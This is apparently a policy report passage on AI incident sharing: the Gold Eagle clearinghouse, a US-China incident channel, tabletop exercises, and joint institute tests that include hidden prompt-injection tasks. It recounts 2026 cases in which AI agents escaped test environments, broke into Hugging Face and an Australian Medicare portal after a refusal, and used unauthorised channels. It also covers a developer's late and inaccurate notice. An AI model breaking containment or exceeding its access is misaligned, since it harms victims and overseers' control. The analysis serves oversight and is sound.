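Section 2 of the June order required the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The White House announced it on 14 July 2026, 12 days late, under the name Gold Eagle, according to The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. The clearinghouse is meant to find, check and repair software flaws before attackers can use AI to exploit them. A senior official told reporters that closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos,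 would do some of the searching.

CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes the Treasury as Gold Eagle's manager, with contributions from CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) instead lists the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as joint managers. CISA matters most to a company with a flaw to report, because Gold Eagle works through CISA's existing disclosure platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute operates VINCE.

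Suppose the bank from the earlier example uses a model to examine payment software it bought from a vendor and finds a serious flaw.

1. The bank reports the flaw. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* explains that anyone can report through VINCE, anonymously if they wish. To take part in the later discussions with the vendor, the bank has to give its contact details.
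2. Gold Eagle's software helps officials check that the flaw is real and merge duplicate reports. If the report meets CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.
3. Officials decide how urgent the case is, and the vendor works on a patch. The bank can answer the vendor's questions if it gave its name.
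4. The agencies pass the details and the remedy to organisations that use the software, and an entry appears on VINCE for the public.
5. Every organisation that uses the software installs the patch on its own systems.

If thieves are already using the flaw to steal money, the bank also has to report through the usual incident channels, because Gold Eagle doesn't replace them.

Merging duplicate reports could save a lot of work. If 40 banks scan the same payment software with similar models, the vendor may get 40 reports of one flaw. If each report takes three hours to read, the vendor would spend 120 hours on a single problem. With one merged report, it could start on the patch the same day. All 40 banks would still have to test the patch and schedule time to take their payment systems offline.

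Critics focus on that last step. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that every security team he has worked with already had more repairs than it could complete. He points out that CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit has more than 1,600 entries, and that federal agencies are missing its mandatory deadlines. Finding flaws faster could just make that list longer.

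Gold Eagle's supporters can reply that a team with too many repairs benefits most from knowing which to do first. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, expects small operators such as local governments to gain the most, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. A town whose one technician can't assess 50 warnings a week can still act on two that come with instructions. The experts in Geller (2026), *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, consider the government's promises overblown but think Gold Eagle could help organisations set priorities.

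The results so far are inconclusive. At the launch, the White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise reports of flaws, but it gave no numbers, and neither does Wiley's September account. The most useful figure would be how long it takes after a report for, say, half of the affected organisations to install the patch. A count of reports would be much less useful, since it would rise even if nobody repaired anything.

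### Who sees a bank's report?

The Treasury's public statements suggest an early emphasis on financial institutions. Banks have particular reason to be careful about what they report, because the Treasury also contains the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. A bank that reports a flaw in its payment system to a Treasury-run clearinghouse will want to know whether its supervisor can read the report, since the supervisor might reasonably ask why the bank ran faulty software for years.

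Other readers could also harm the bank. The vendor has to see the report, and it may also supply the bank's competitors. If officials run a developer's model on code the bank has submitted, the developer may be able to see the code, depending on who hosts the model. If details became public before the patch was ready, thieves could use them to attack the bank's payment system.

Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that there was little detail about how the government would protect companies that report, which he thought could make them hesitate, especially over unfixed flaws. Wiley points to a 2015 law that shields some sharing of cybersecurity information from lawsuits and regulatory action. But the law was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and lawyers were unsure whether it covered everything Gold Eagle does.

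The bank can reduce the risk by reporting anonymously and describing only the vendor's software, not its own network. This protects it fairly well if many banks use the product, but if only three do, anyone trying to identify the bank has just three candidates. Anonymity also keeps the bank out of the discussion with the vendor, so it may not hear when a patch is coming.

Banks also have alternatives to Gold Eagle. Cybersecurity Dive reports that JPMorgan Chase has joined Cisco, Cloudflare and others in Athena, a system led by the security company Chainguard that coordinates repairs to open-source software. A company can use both systems, so this doesn't show that the bank distrusts Gold Eagle. The government has not named Gold Eagle's participants, although Anthropic has said it will take part. The government would probably do more to win over banks by publishing the list and stating plainly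 which officials can read a report than by promising speed again.

### A proposed centre and a hotline to China

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed another channel, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Many industries already have such a centre, through which companies warn each other about attacks. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the new one and use it to spread warnings about AI security across critical infrastructure.

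The centre does not appear to be operating. Wiley's September survey of new options for sharing AI-discovered flaws covers Gold Eagle, state programmes and private projects, but doesn't mention it. Meserole told the House subcommittee that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than building new institutions. His own organisation runs one of those channels, but his argument is fair. A hospital that already gets warnings from a health-sector centre would gain little from a second feed with the same contents. A new centre would be more useful if it wrote warnings about AI models for existing centres that lack the expertise to do so.

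The most ambitious plan between governments is a channel for the United States and China to communicate about AI incidents. President Trump and President Xi agreed to it at their Washington summit in September 2026, along with a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House announcement, reported in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), gave no details of how the channel would work.

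Suppose an American developer's agent escapes during a test and gets into the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials see an intrusion from American servers and have to decide whether it is an attack. A quick message could tell them that it was an accident, that the developer has stopped the agent and which IP addresses it used. The message alone would prove little, because a government that had ordered the attack could send the same one. The addresses would help, since Chinese engineers could check whether the traffic from them had stopped.

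A US-China channel for reporting AI incidents would require several things that the two governments have not yet announced. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic systems that require big AI companies to report serious incidents. The US government could not warn China about an AI model's escape, for example, if the developer had not reported it. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and each would need technical staff to handle the messages.

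The threshold for sending a message is hard to set. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo thinks unauthorised access by an AI agent would be a likely trigger, which would prompt a message in the power company case before the blackout. Triolo's threshold seems better for avoiding a crisis, because the risk of misunderstanding begins when someone notices the intrusion. But it would also produce more messages, and each one could reveal something about an American model's abilities or how well China monitors its networks.

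The US-China channel was not yet working as of 17 November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that day that Trump and Xi would try to bring it closer to completion at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November. It was still unclear what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end.

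## What do joint exercises test, and what have they shown?

A channel between companies and agencies can fail in an emergency if nobody answers the phone, or if the person who answers doesn't know what they are authorised to decide. Organisations can find such problems in advance with a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through the decisions they would make in an invented incident.

### How a tabletop exercise runs

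The organisers first write a scenario and divide it into stages. CISA's first AI exercise, in June 2024, had three stages. In its scenario, hackers got round an AI defence agent that an organisation had customised for its email system, according to Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024).

The organisers hand out new facts, called injects, at set times in each stage. In a story like this one, the first inject might be an employee's complaint about a strange email, and the second a sign that the agent has been letting such emails through for a week. Each organisation then says what it would do, such as whether it would switch the agent off or call the FBI. The organisers can also give a fact to only one participant, so the others learn it only if that participant shares it. CISA held back some of the government players,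 presumably to make the companies decide when to involve them.

Afterwards the participants review their decisions and agree on what to fix. This works best if each correction has an owner and a date.

In a tabletop exercise, staff discuss a scenario without touching a working system. In a live drill, they might cancel a test account and discover that its access key keeps working for another 20 minutes, which a discussion would probably miss. Joint model testing examines the model rather than the people. Several institutes run the same tests on one model and compare their results.

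### CISA's two exercises

The first exercise lasted four hours and took place at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. CISA counted more than 50 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, the FBI and the NSA. Foreign government offices also took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA's list of participants includes no hospital, bank or utility.

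CISA later published the scenario. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, a notice from the water industry's centre for sharing threat information, says that each stage comes with injects, discussion questions and the outcomes CISA hoped for. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the objectives as establishing what information participants could share about an attack on an AI system, how companies would respond as the attack developed, and where their plans and the government's needed work. WaterISAC encouraged its members to reuse the scenario, which would let a small water company rehearse with little more than an afternoon of staff time.

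The second exercise, in San Francisco in September 2024, concerned an incident in financial services. This time the participants included deployers, which were critical infrastructure operators putting AI into their own systems. These operators and the AI companies tested a draft of CISA's playbook for AI security incidents. Cisco, which took part in both exercises, credits the second with making the playbook practical.

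The finished playbook's guidance on voluntary reports and CISA's response to them follows from the exercises' objectives. CISA says about 150 specialists shaped the document by taking part, but it doesn't say which passages came from which discussion or what the participants got wrong. All ten companies that CISA quoted after the first exercise praised it, and none mentioned a problem.

### When institutes test the same model

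If governments share a release rule that depends on a test score, their tests need to give the same result. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a first attempt at this in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used easy public benchmarks because they wanted to compare their methods, not to learn something new about the model.

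| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, per cent correct | 89.9, later 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

In mathematics, Singapore's first result was 6.5 points below the American one, although both teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The institutes shared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how they extracted the model's answers and how long they let it reason. After they corrected these, the gap was 0.2 points.

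The reading comprehension scores differed because the American team chose to tell the model to reason step by step and to spend more time improving its prompts. If a release rule restricted any model that scored above 80 on a test of hacking skill, gaps like these would lead the Americans to restrict a model that the British and Singaporeans would allow on general sale. The American approach is probably the better guide to danger, since a criminal will also work on his prompts. More importantly, a shared threshold means little unless the testers also agree on how much effort to put into getting a high score from the model.

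A second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A third tested agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The network published the results of the third exercise in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The United States was not listed as a participant, although the testers used CAISI's version of one benchmark.

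*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that third exercise in detail. In one half of it, the institutes gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, all involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, while in others the request was innocent but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to steal data. The larger model passed between 33 and 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14 and 35 per cent.

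These failure rates, about half for the larger model, count cases where an agent refused an innocent task or couldn't operate the tools, as well as cases where it did harm. About 30 per cent of innocent tasks in English failed because of errors in execution. A model can also look safer than it is because it lacks the skill to complete a harmful task. The Canadian team found that in Farsi the agents often began harmful tasks but couldn't finish them, and expects them to become less safe in that language as they become more capable.

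The institutes also used two other models to judge the agents' behaviour. The better judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The judges were usually more lenient than the human reviewers. In one case an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classed the request as innocent. A government that relied on these models alone would therefore tend to underestimate the danger.

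In the other half, the British, European and Australian testers gave two open-weight models 119 hacking puzzles from two sets. They usually let each model try a puzzle ten times and varied one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text the models could process barely helped. In one set, a keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues attribute four of ten failed attempts to that mistake. A stronger model might have worked round such faults, but they shouldn't determine whether a model is released.

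This is firmer evidence than the CISA exercises have produced, because the institutes published scores and explained many of the differences. But it is evidence about testing methods, not about whether the institutes could agree on what to do about a dangerous model a week before its launch.

### Exercises since 2024

Financial authorities have the clearest plans for more exercises. In October 2026, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors agreed to hold tabletop exercises on cyberattacks that use frontier AI, according to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*. They will test their existing procedures and use the results to revise their manuals. Private banks may take part, depending on the scenario. A Japanese official who described the plan didn't mention AI developers. Leaving developers out would be a mistake if the scenario involves misuse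 of a commercial model, since the model's developer may be the first to detect the misuse and the quickest to stop it.

Banks had already started to practise among themselves. FS-ISAC (2024), the financial industry's centre for sharing threat information, offered its members a half-day exercise in October 2024 on deepfakes that damage public confidence in the financial system. It invited staff who worked on AI, liquidity and brand reputation, which made sense because such an attack could start a bank run without breaching any bank's systems.

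Developers hold exercises too. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* reports that OpenAI told Axios its teams work through possible crises. AI companies are now considering scenarios that include a swarm of agents escaping from an internal test. This is very different from the hacked email agent of 2024, and it is plausible after the summer of 2026. But an exercise inside one company can't show whether its customers would respond when contacted, or whether an agency would know how to act on a call.

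### Do exercises improve real responses?

Joint exercises probably bring some benefit. For example, a participant who discovers that the emergency number belongs to someone who left last year can correct it the same day. The Reston exercise took about 200 hours of experts' time, which is worthwhile if it prevents one long delay in a serious incident.

Exercises can also create false confidence. Participants know that an incident is coming, the right people are already in the room, and admitting a mistake doesn't hurt a company's share price. A developer that shares everything during an exercise may wait for its lawyers' approval before sharing information in a real incident.

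CISA's accounts of the two AI exercises give the number of participants and the document that resulted, but no response times and no comparison with a later incident, so they don't show whether real responses improved. CISA did publish an after-action report, *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), on the national cyber exercise of that name. A similar report on the AI exercises would help other organisations avoid the mistakes made in them. But it would describe behaviour in a rehearsal, so it couldn't show by itself that real responses had improved.

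Organisers can test whether an exercise helps by choosing at random which companies hold it first. Comparing companies that hold exercises with companies that don't would be misleading, because well-prepared companies are more likely to volunteer. Suppose 40 hospital suppliers want to take part. The organisers choose 20 at random to hold their exercise in spring, and the others hold theirs in autumn. In summer, the organisers ring all 40 on an unannounced night and time how long it takes to reach someone with authority to suspend an account. If the typical time is 20 minutes in the first group and 50 in the second, the exercise probably helped. With only 40 companies, the test would miss a small benefit, though a small benefit matters less in an emergency.

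### A night at a hospital supplier

An exercise is most useful for shared operating rules when it tests one particular rule. Suppose a company supplies the software that controls infusion pumps in hospitals. Its security team has vetted access to a frontier model with reduced refusals, so that it can look for flaws in the company's own product. The developer, the supplier and CISA have agreed on this rule:

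- The developer or the supplier may suspend a single account at once, without asking the other.
- The developer may suspend all the supplier's accounts only if the misuse spreads to a second account, or if nobody with authority at the supplier answers within 15 minutes.
- CISA can't suspend anyone. The companies must notify it within an hour of discovering the misuse, and it warns other hospitals.
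- A suspended account comes back only when both companies agree.

This gives the developer less freedom than Anthropic's current terms, under which Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion. In return, the supplier knows when it might lose a tool it needs.

In the scenario, a thief has stolen a tester's access key. The organisers release three sets of facts.

| Time | New facts | Who receives them | Decision |
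|---|---|---|---|
| 01:10 | The tester's account asks for a working attack on the pump software, from an unfamiliar network | Developer | Suspend the account, or ring the supplier first? |
| 01:40 | A hospital says that someone with a supplier login has restarted its pump server | Supplier | Is this an attack, and should the developer know? |
| 02:30 | A second account sends similar requests; the supplier's engineers are using a third to write a repair | Developer learns of the second account, supplier of the repair | Suspend every account, including the engineers'? |

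The first decision is difficult because the request looks legitimate. The team has permission to attack this software, and it might well be working late before a release. At 01:40 each company has only part of the information. CISA receives nothing from the organisers, so it finds out only if somebody calls. At 02:30 the rule allows the developer to suspend everyone, but that would also stop the repair. The participants may conclude that the rule needs an exception for one named repair account.

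An independent observer should record these results:

- minutes from 01:10 until someone with authority at the developer, the supplier and CISA knows of the misuse (an automatic alert doesn't count until a person has read it)
- minutes until each stolen account stops working
- minutes for which the supplier's own engineers lose access
- minutes until other hospitals receive a warning they can act on
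- the share of participants who can say, when asked separately, who may suspend one account and who may suspend them all

Suppose the developer finds out at 01:16, the supplier at 01:52 and CISA at 03:05, which is 6, 42 and 115 minutes after the first request. If someone suspends the first account at 01:55, the thief has had it for 45 minutes, 39 of them after the developer found out. Faster detection could have shortened that time by six minutes at most. The developer could have shortened it far more by using its right to suspend the account at once. The developer also broke the one-hour rule, because CISA found out 109 minutes after it did.

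These times mean little if everyone sits around one table in the afternoon, so the participants should work in separate rooms and use their real phone numbers and reporting forms. A few weeks later, the organisers should run a short live drill on an unannounced night, with a harmless test account and no connection to a hospital. One senior person at each organisation would know beforehand and could stop the drill if a real emergency began. For the exercise material, the supplier could start with CISA's (2024) ready-made exercise on a compromised supplier and add the developer's part.

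A later round could include a second developer. In a recent campaign against South Korean financial firms, a hacker allegedly used several AI tools, including Chinese models and Claude Code. In the exercise, the thief could switch to the second developer's model as soon as the first developer suspends the account. The observer would also record how long the first developer takes to warn the second, and whether the warning contains enough detail to find the thief.

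## Who was told what, and when, in the incidents of 2026?

CISA published no response times from its exercises, but two real incidents in the summer of 2026 provide some. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into an Australian government portal for health statistics. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, but the Australian agency learned of the one on its portal only when OpenAI wrote to it 12 weeks later.

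### Hugging Face found the intruder first

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems when their usual refusals were reduced. The models were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system |
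| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents probably carried out the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds that the models used four accounts on four other services during the incident |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research publish their own analysis |

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face promised to contact any affected customers and partners directly, although it was still working out whether there were any. OpenAI's security team had meanwhile noticed odd activity on its own side, according to OpenAI's (2026) notice of 21 July. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the team understood the activity only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face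 had already done so.

OpenAI then disclosed its part publicly within a day. It also told the maker of a software product about a flaw the models had exploited, and said it would notify the owners of the other services. But Hugging Face had announced the attack five days earlier and was already investigating it, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its part quiet for long. The company was slower when no victim had raised the alarm. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about agents that had used the wiki as a message board.

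It is harder to say when OpenAI should have known. The behaviour behind the attack emerged in its research environment in May, according to CyberScoop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Both accounts rest on OpenAI's own technical report. METR and Redwood could have checked that report independently, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91 pages therefore don't cover the weeks when a warning inside the company would have been most useful.

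### The Medicare portal and the public mailbox

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service refused it some information, the model found a way into the portal and opened non-public files. The portal holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records.

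Emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November record the notification almost hour by hour. The dates below are in Australian time and mostly come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
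| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, finds the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline |
| 17 September | The agency briefs the responsible minister's advisers |
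| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute hear of the incident |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

The email came 12 weeks after the intrusion. OpenAI was unaware of what its model had done for roughly the first eight of those weeks, then knew for the last four without telling Australia. During those four weeks and for five days after the email, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it.

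OpenAI attributed the four weeks to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Yet the notice still seems to have been wrong on one important point. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and the agency repeated this assurance in a briefing for its minister. Eighteen days after the email, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, in a statement relayed by IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

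Later disclosures also cast doubt on the government's first public account. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agents' contact with three other government sites appeared to be "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later said its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health agency's reporting system, and had tried unsuccessfully to get round access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Officials who repeat a developer's early findings should probably describe them as preliminary.

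During the nine days inside the government, Services Australia staff first checked that the flaw was real, because they had received what looked like a report of a software flaw. That took until after the weekend. They then rated the incident's impact as low, which described the damage fairly but left out the new feature of the case, that a developer had lost control of a model. The AI Safety Institute, the body best placed to recognise this, was among the last to hear. A ministerial adviser suggested telling it because "we will get asked when they were advised".

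The minister's staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A short silence can protect a system during repairs, but the portal was already offline. It would be better to agree on a publication deadline in advance, so that neither side can delay by saying the other has not consented.

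### Could an earlier warning have prevented a later case?

Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, reached real organisations. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, whose setup let the models reach systems outside the test. The earliest case dated from April, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September. Models also took unauthorised actions in UK AISI's July tests, but the institute had deliberately given them internet access.

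Anthropic's first case came before the intrusion into Australia's Medicare, but Anthropic may not have known about it in time to warn anyone in April. It disclosed its cases nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that it found them by searching old records after the Hugging Face attack. Even if Anthropic had known earlier, a warning about a badly configured test might not have helped OpenAI, because its Medicare agent was supposed to be using the public internet.

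OpenAI's own two cases show the same difficulty. The Medicare intrusion happened 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had caught it that day, the obvious fix would have been an alarm for research agents that try to get round a refusal. But the July models had no permission to use the internet, and stopping them required a better-sealed test environment. An alarm on all unexpected internet traffic might have caught both, but to have it in place by July, OpenAI would have had to draw a broad lesson from a single odd event in June. OpenAI now has something like this alarm, according to its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon.

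OpenAI already had the warnings most likely to have prevented the July attack, and could have acted on them without notice from another company. The warnings came from the same research environment, showed models breaking out of tests, and were weeks old when the attack began.

Disclosure helped people find earlier cases. OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion while reviewing past training and tests in response to the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's head of safeguards told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts after the same incident and found no intrusion into an Australian government site. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so more late notices may follow.

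### The deadlines in California, New York and the EU

SB 53 is California's 2025 law on frontier AI. New York's RAISE Act is similar and covers mostly the same developers. In the EU, the Code of Practice adds deadlines to the AI Act's general duty to report serious incidents.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | Largely the same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
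| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of frontier models, defined much as in California | Signatories whose models pose a systemic risk |
| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
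| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| Medicare deadline, counted from 12 August | 27 August | 15 August | 17 August, as a cybersecurity breach |
| How late the email was | 14 days | 26 days | 24 days |

OpenAI's email would have missed all these deadlines, but probably none of them applied. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent reading spending statistics falls far short of that threshold. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI has not described the agent as deceiving the company itself. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and its definition would have excluded the case for the same reasons.

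The EU deadline is a closer fit because it covers cybersecurity breaches, but only serious ones. The AI Act's duties also apply to models on the European market, but OpenAI never intended to release this one, and the victim was in Australia.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify under SB 53. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and communicated through unauthorised channels. A lawyer could argue that this was deception aimed at escaping oversight. Another could reply that the models broke through a barrier without hiding anything, or that an attack on one company did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. If the law applied, OpenAI had until 4 August to tell the state, and its public notice of 21 July would not have counted as a report. Outsiders can't easily find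 out whether it filed one, because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

A more basic gap is that these rules require a developer to report to an authority in Sacramento, New York or Brussels, but not to tell the organisation its model broke into. Even if all three had applied, OpenAI could have met every deadline while Services Australia kept running a vulnerable portal. A rule for cases like this should require the developer to notify the victim first and then the regulator, even if no one has been hurt.

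Australia may adopt a broader duty. On 10 November, its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the Medicare breach. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. Such a duty would cover the Medicare breach without requiring an injury. The published review creates no duty and sets no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out, although CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says companies will have to report immediately. The government expects to bring in AI safety legislation in 2027.

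### Why the notices came late

A developer that discovers an intrusion weeks after the event should send a short first notice before it finishes reconstructing what its model did from logs, even though a false alarm could embarrass it and waste the recipient's time. By 12 August, OpenAI could presumably have told Services Australia which server was involved, when the agent had entered it, and whom to call in San Francisco. The agency could then have taken the portal offline and examined its own logs while OpenAI examined its transcripts. Kwon now accepts this, and told the October hearing that OpenAI would notify first and work through the facts with the affected organisation, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He gave an example from the previous week, when the company had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within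 48 hours.

Legal exposure may also have delayed OpenAI, though there is no direct evidence that it did. Unauthorised access to a computer is a crime in Australia, so a developer that reports such an intrusion gives the police much of the evidence they need for a case. After the announcement, ministers openly discussed whether OpenAI had broken the law. The police later told parliament that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Even so, a cautious lawyer will want to review the full notice before it goes out, and is unlikely to recommend sending it early.

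OpenAI also used the wrong address. Kwon said staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. A named contact who answered the phone at night would have saved the day and a half before anyone read the email, and perhaps several of the nine days before it reached the prime minister's office. It wouldn't have shortened the four weeks before OpenAI wrote. OpenAI did have senior contacts. HeadTopics reports that Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email. The wording may have mattered as much as the address. OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability", which was the kind of message the mailbox was set up to receive. Staff would probably have passed the email on faster if it had said "Our model broke into your server on 18 June".

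### What aviation does differently

Aviation had a similar problem with warnings that didn't reach everyone who needed them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach procedure, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots but not TWA's.

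The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, gives people a reason to report such near misses. Suppose a pilot descends below her assigned altitude by mistake. If she sends NASA a report within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will normally not fine her or suspend her licence, even if it learns of the violation from someone else. NASA removes her name before it shares the lesson. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot can't rely on it if the FAA has found her in violation within the previous five years. Because NASA runs the system, the pilot doesn't have to report her mistake to the agency that could suspend her licence.

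Under a similar bargain for AI, a developer that notifies the victim and a neutral body within 72 hours of discovering an accidental intrusion might pay no regulatory fine for the intrusion itself. A developer that knows and waits would lose that protection. In the Medicare case, this would have given OpenAI's lawyers a reason to give notice by 15 August. Australia is considering something similar. According to HeadTopics, companies that report in time are expected to get some protection from penalties.

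European aviation law requires reporting and also protects the staff who report. Airlines must report certain occurrences within 72 hours and send preliminary results of their analysis within 30 days of the first notice. Staff who report in good faith are largely protected from punishment, unless they acted wilfully or with gross negligence. The same two deadlines would suit AI incidents well.

Some of the aviation model won't transfer to AI. A pilot is hard to identify from a report because thousands of others file them too, but only a handful of companies could have filed a report about a swarm of agents from a very capable unreleased model. The victim also needs to know who broke in so that it can check its logs properly. The FAA can promise leniency because it holds most of the power to punish a pilot, but a developer may face prosecutors, regulators and civil claims in several countries,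 and no single agency can promise leniency for all of them. An agency shouldn't waive the victim's claim for damages even if it could.

Protection would probably help individual employees more. An engineer who sees a model escape a test in May might worry that reporting it would delay a project or blame a colleague. If staff could have reported confidentially to someone outside the project, OpenAI's early warning signs might have reached people able to stop the July tests, though it is unclear whether staff understood those signs at the time.

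None of this shortens the eight weeks in which OpenAI didn't know about the Medicare intrusion, since every reporting deadline starts at discovery. To shorten that period, a rule would have to require developers to check the records of any test with internet access soon afterwards, say within a week. OpenAI's later review covered billions of runs, so automated monitors would have to do most of the checking. But if OpenAI had checked by 25 June, a warning could have reached Services Australia before the attack on Hugging Face began.

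## Which parts of the rules need to be secret, and what does secrecy cost?

A developer that sends an early warning usually has to reveal information it would rather keep private, such as what an unreleased model can do. The agency that receives the warning has secrets too, including its own tests. Some of this information could cause harm if the wrong people got it, but a lot of harmless information is kept secret only because it is in the same document.

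### Who gets hurt

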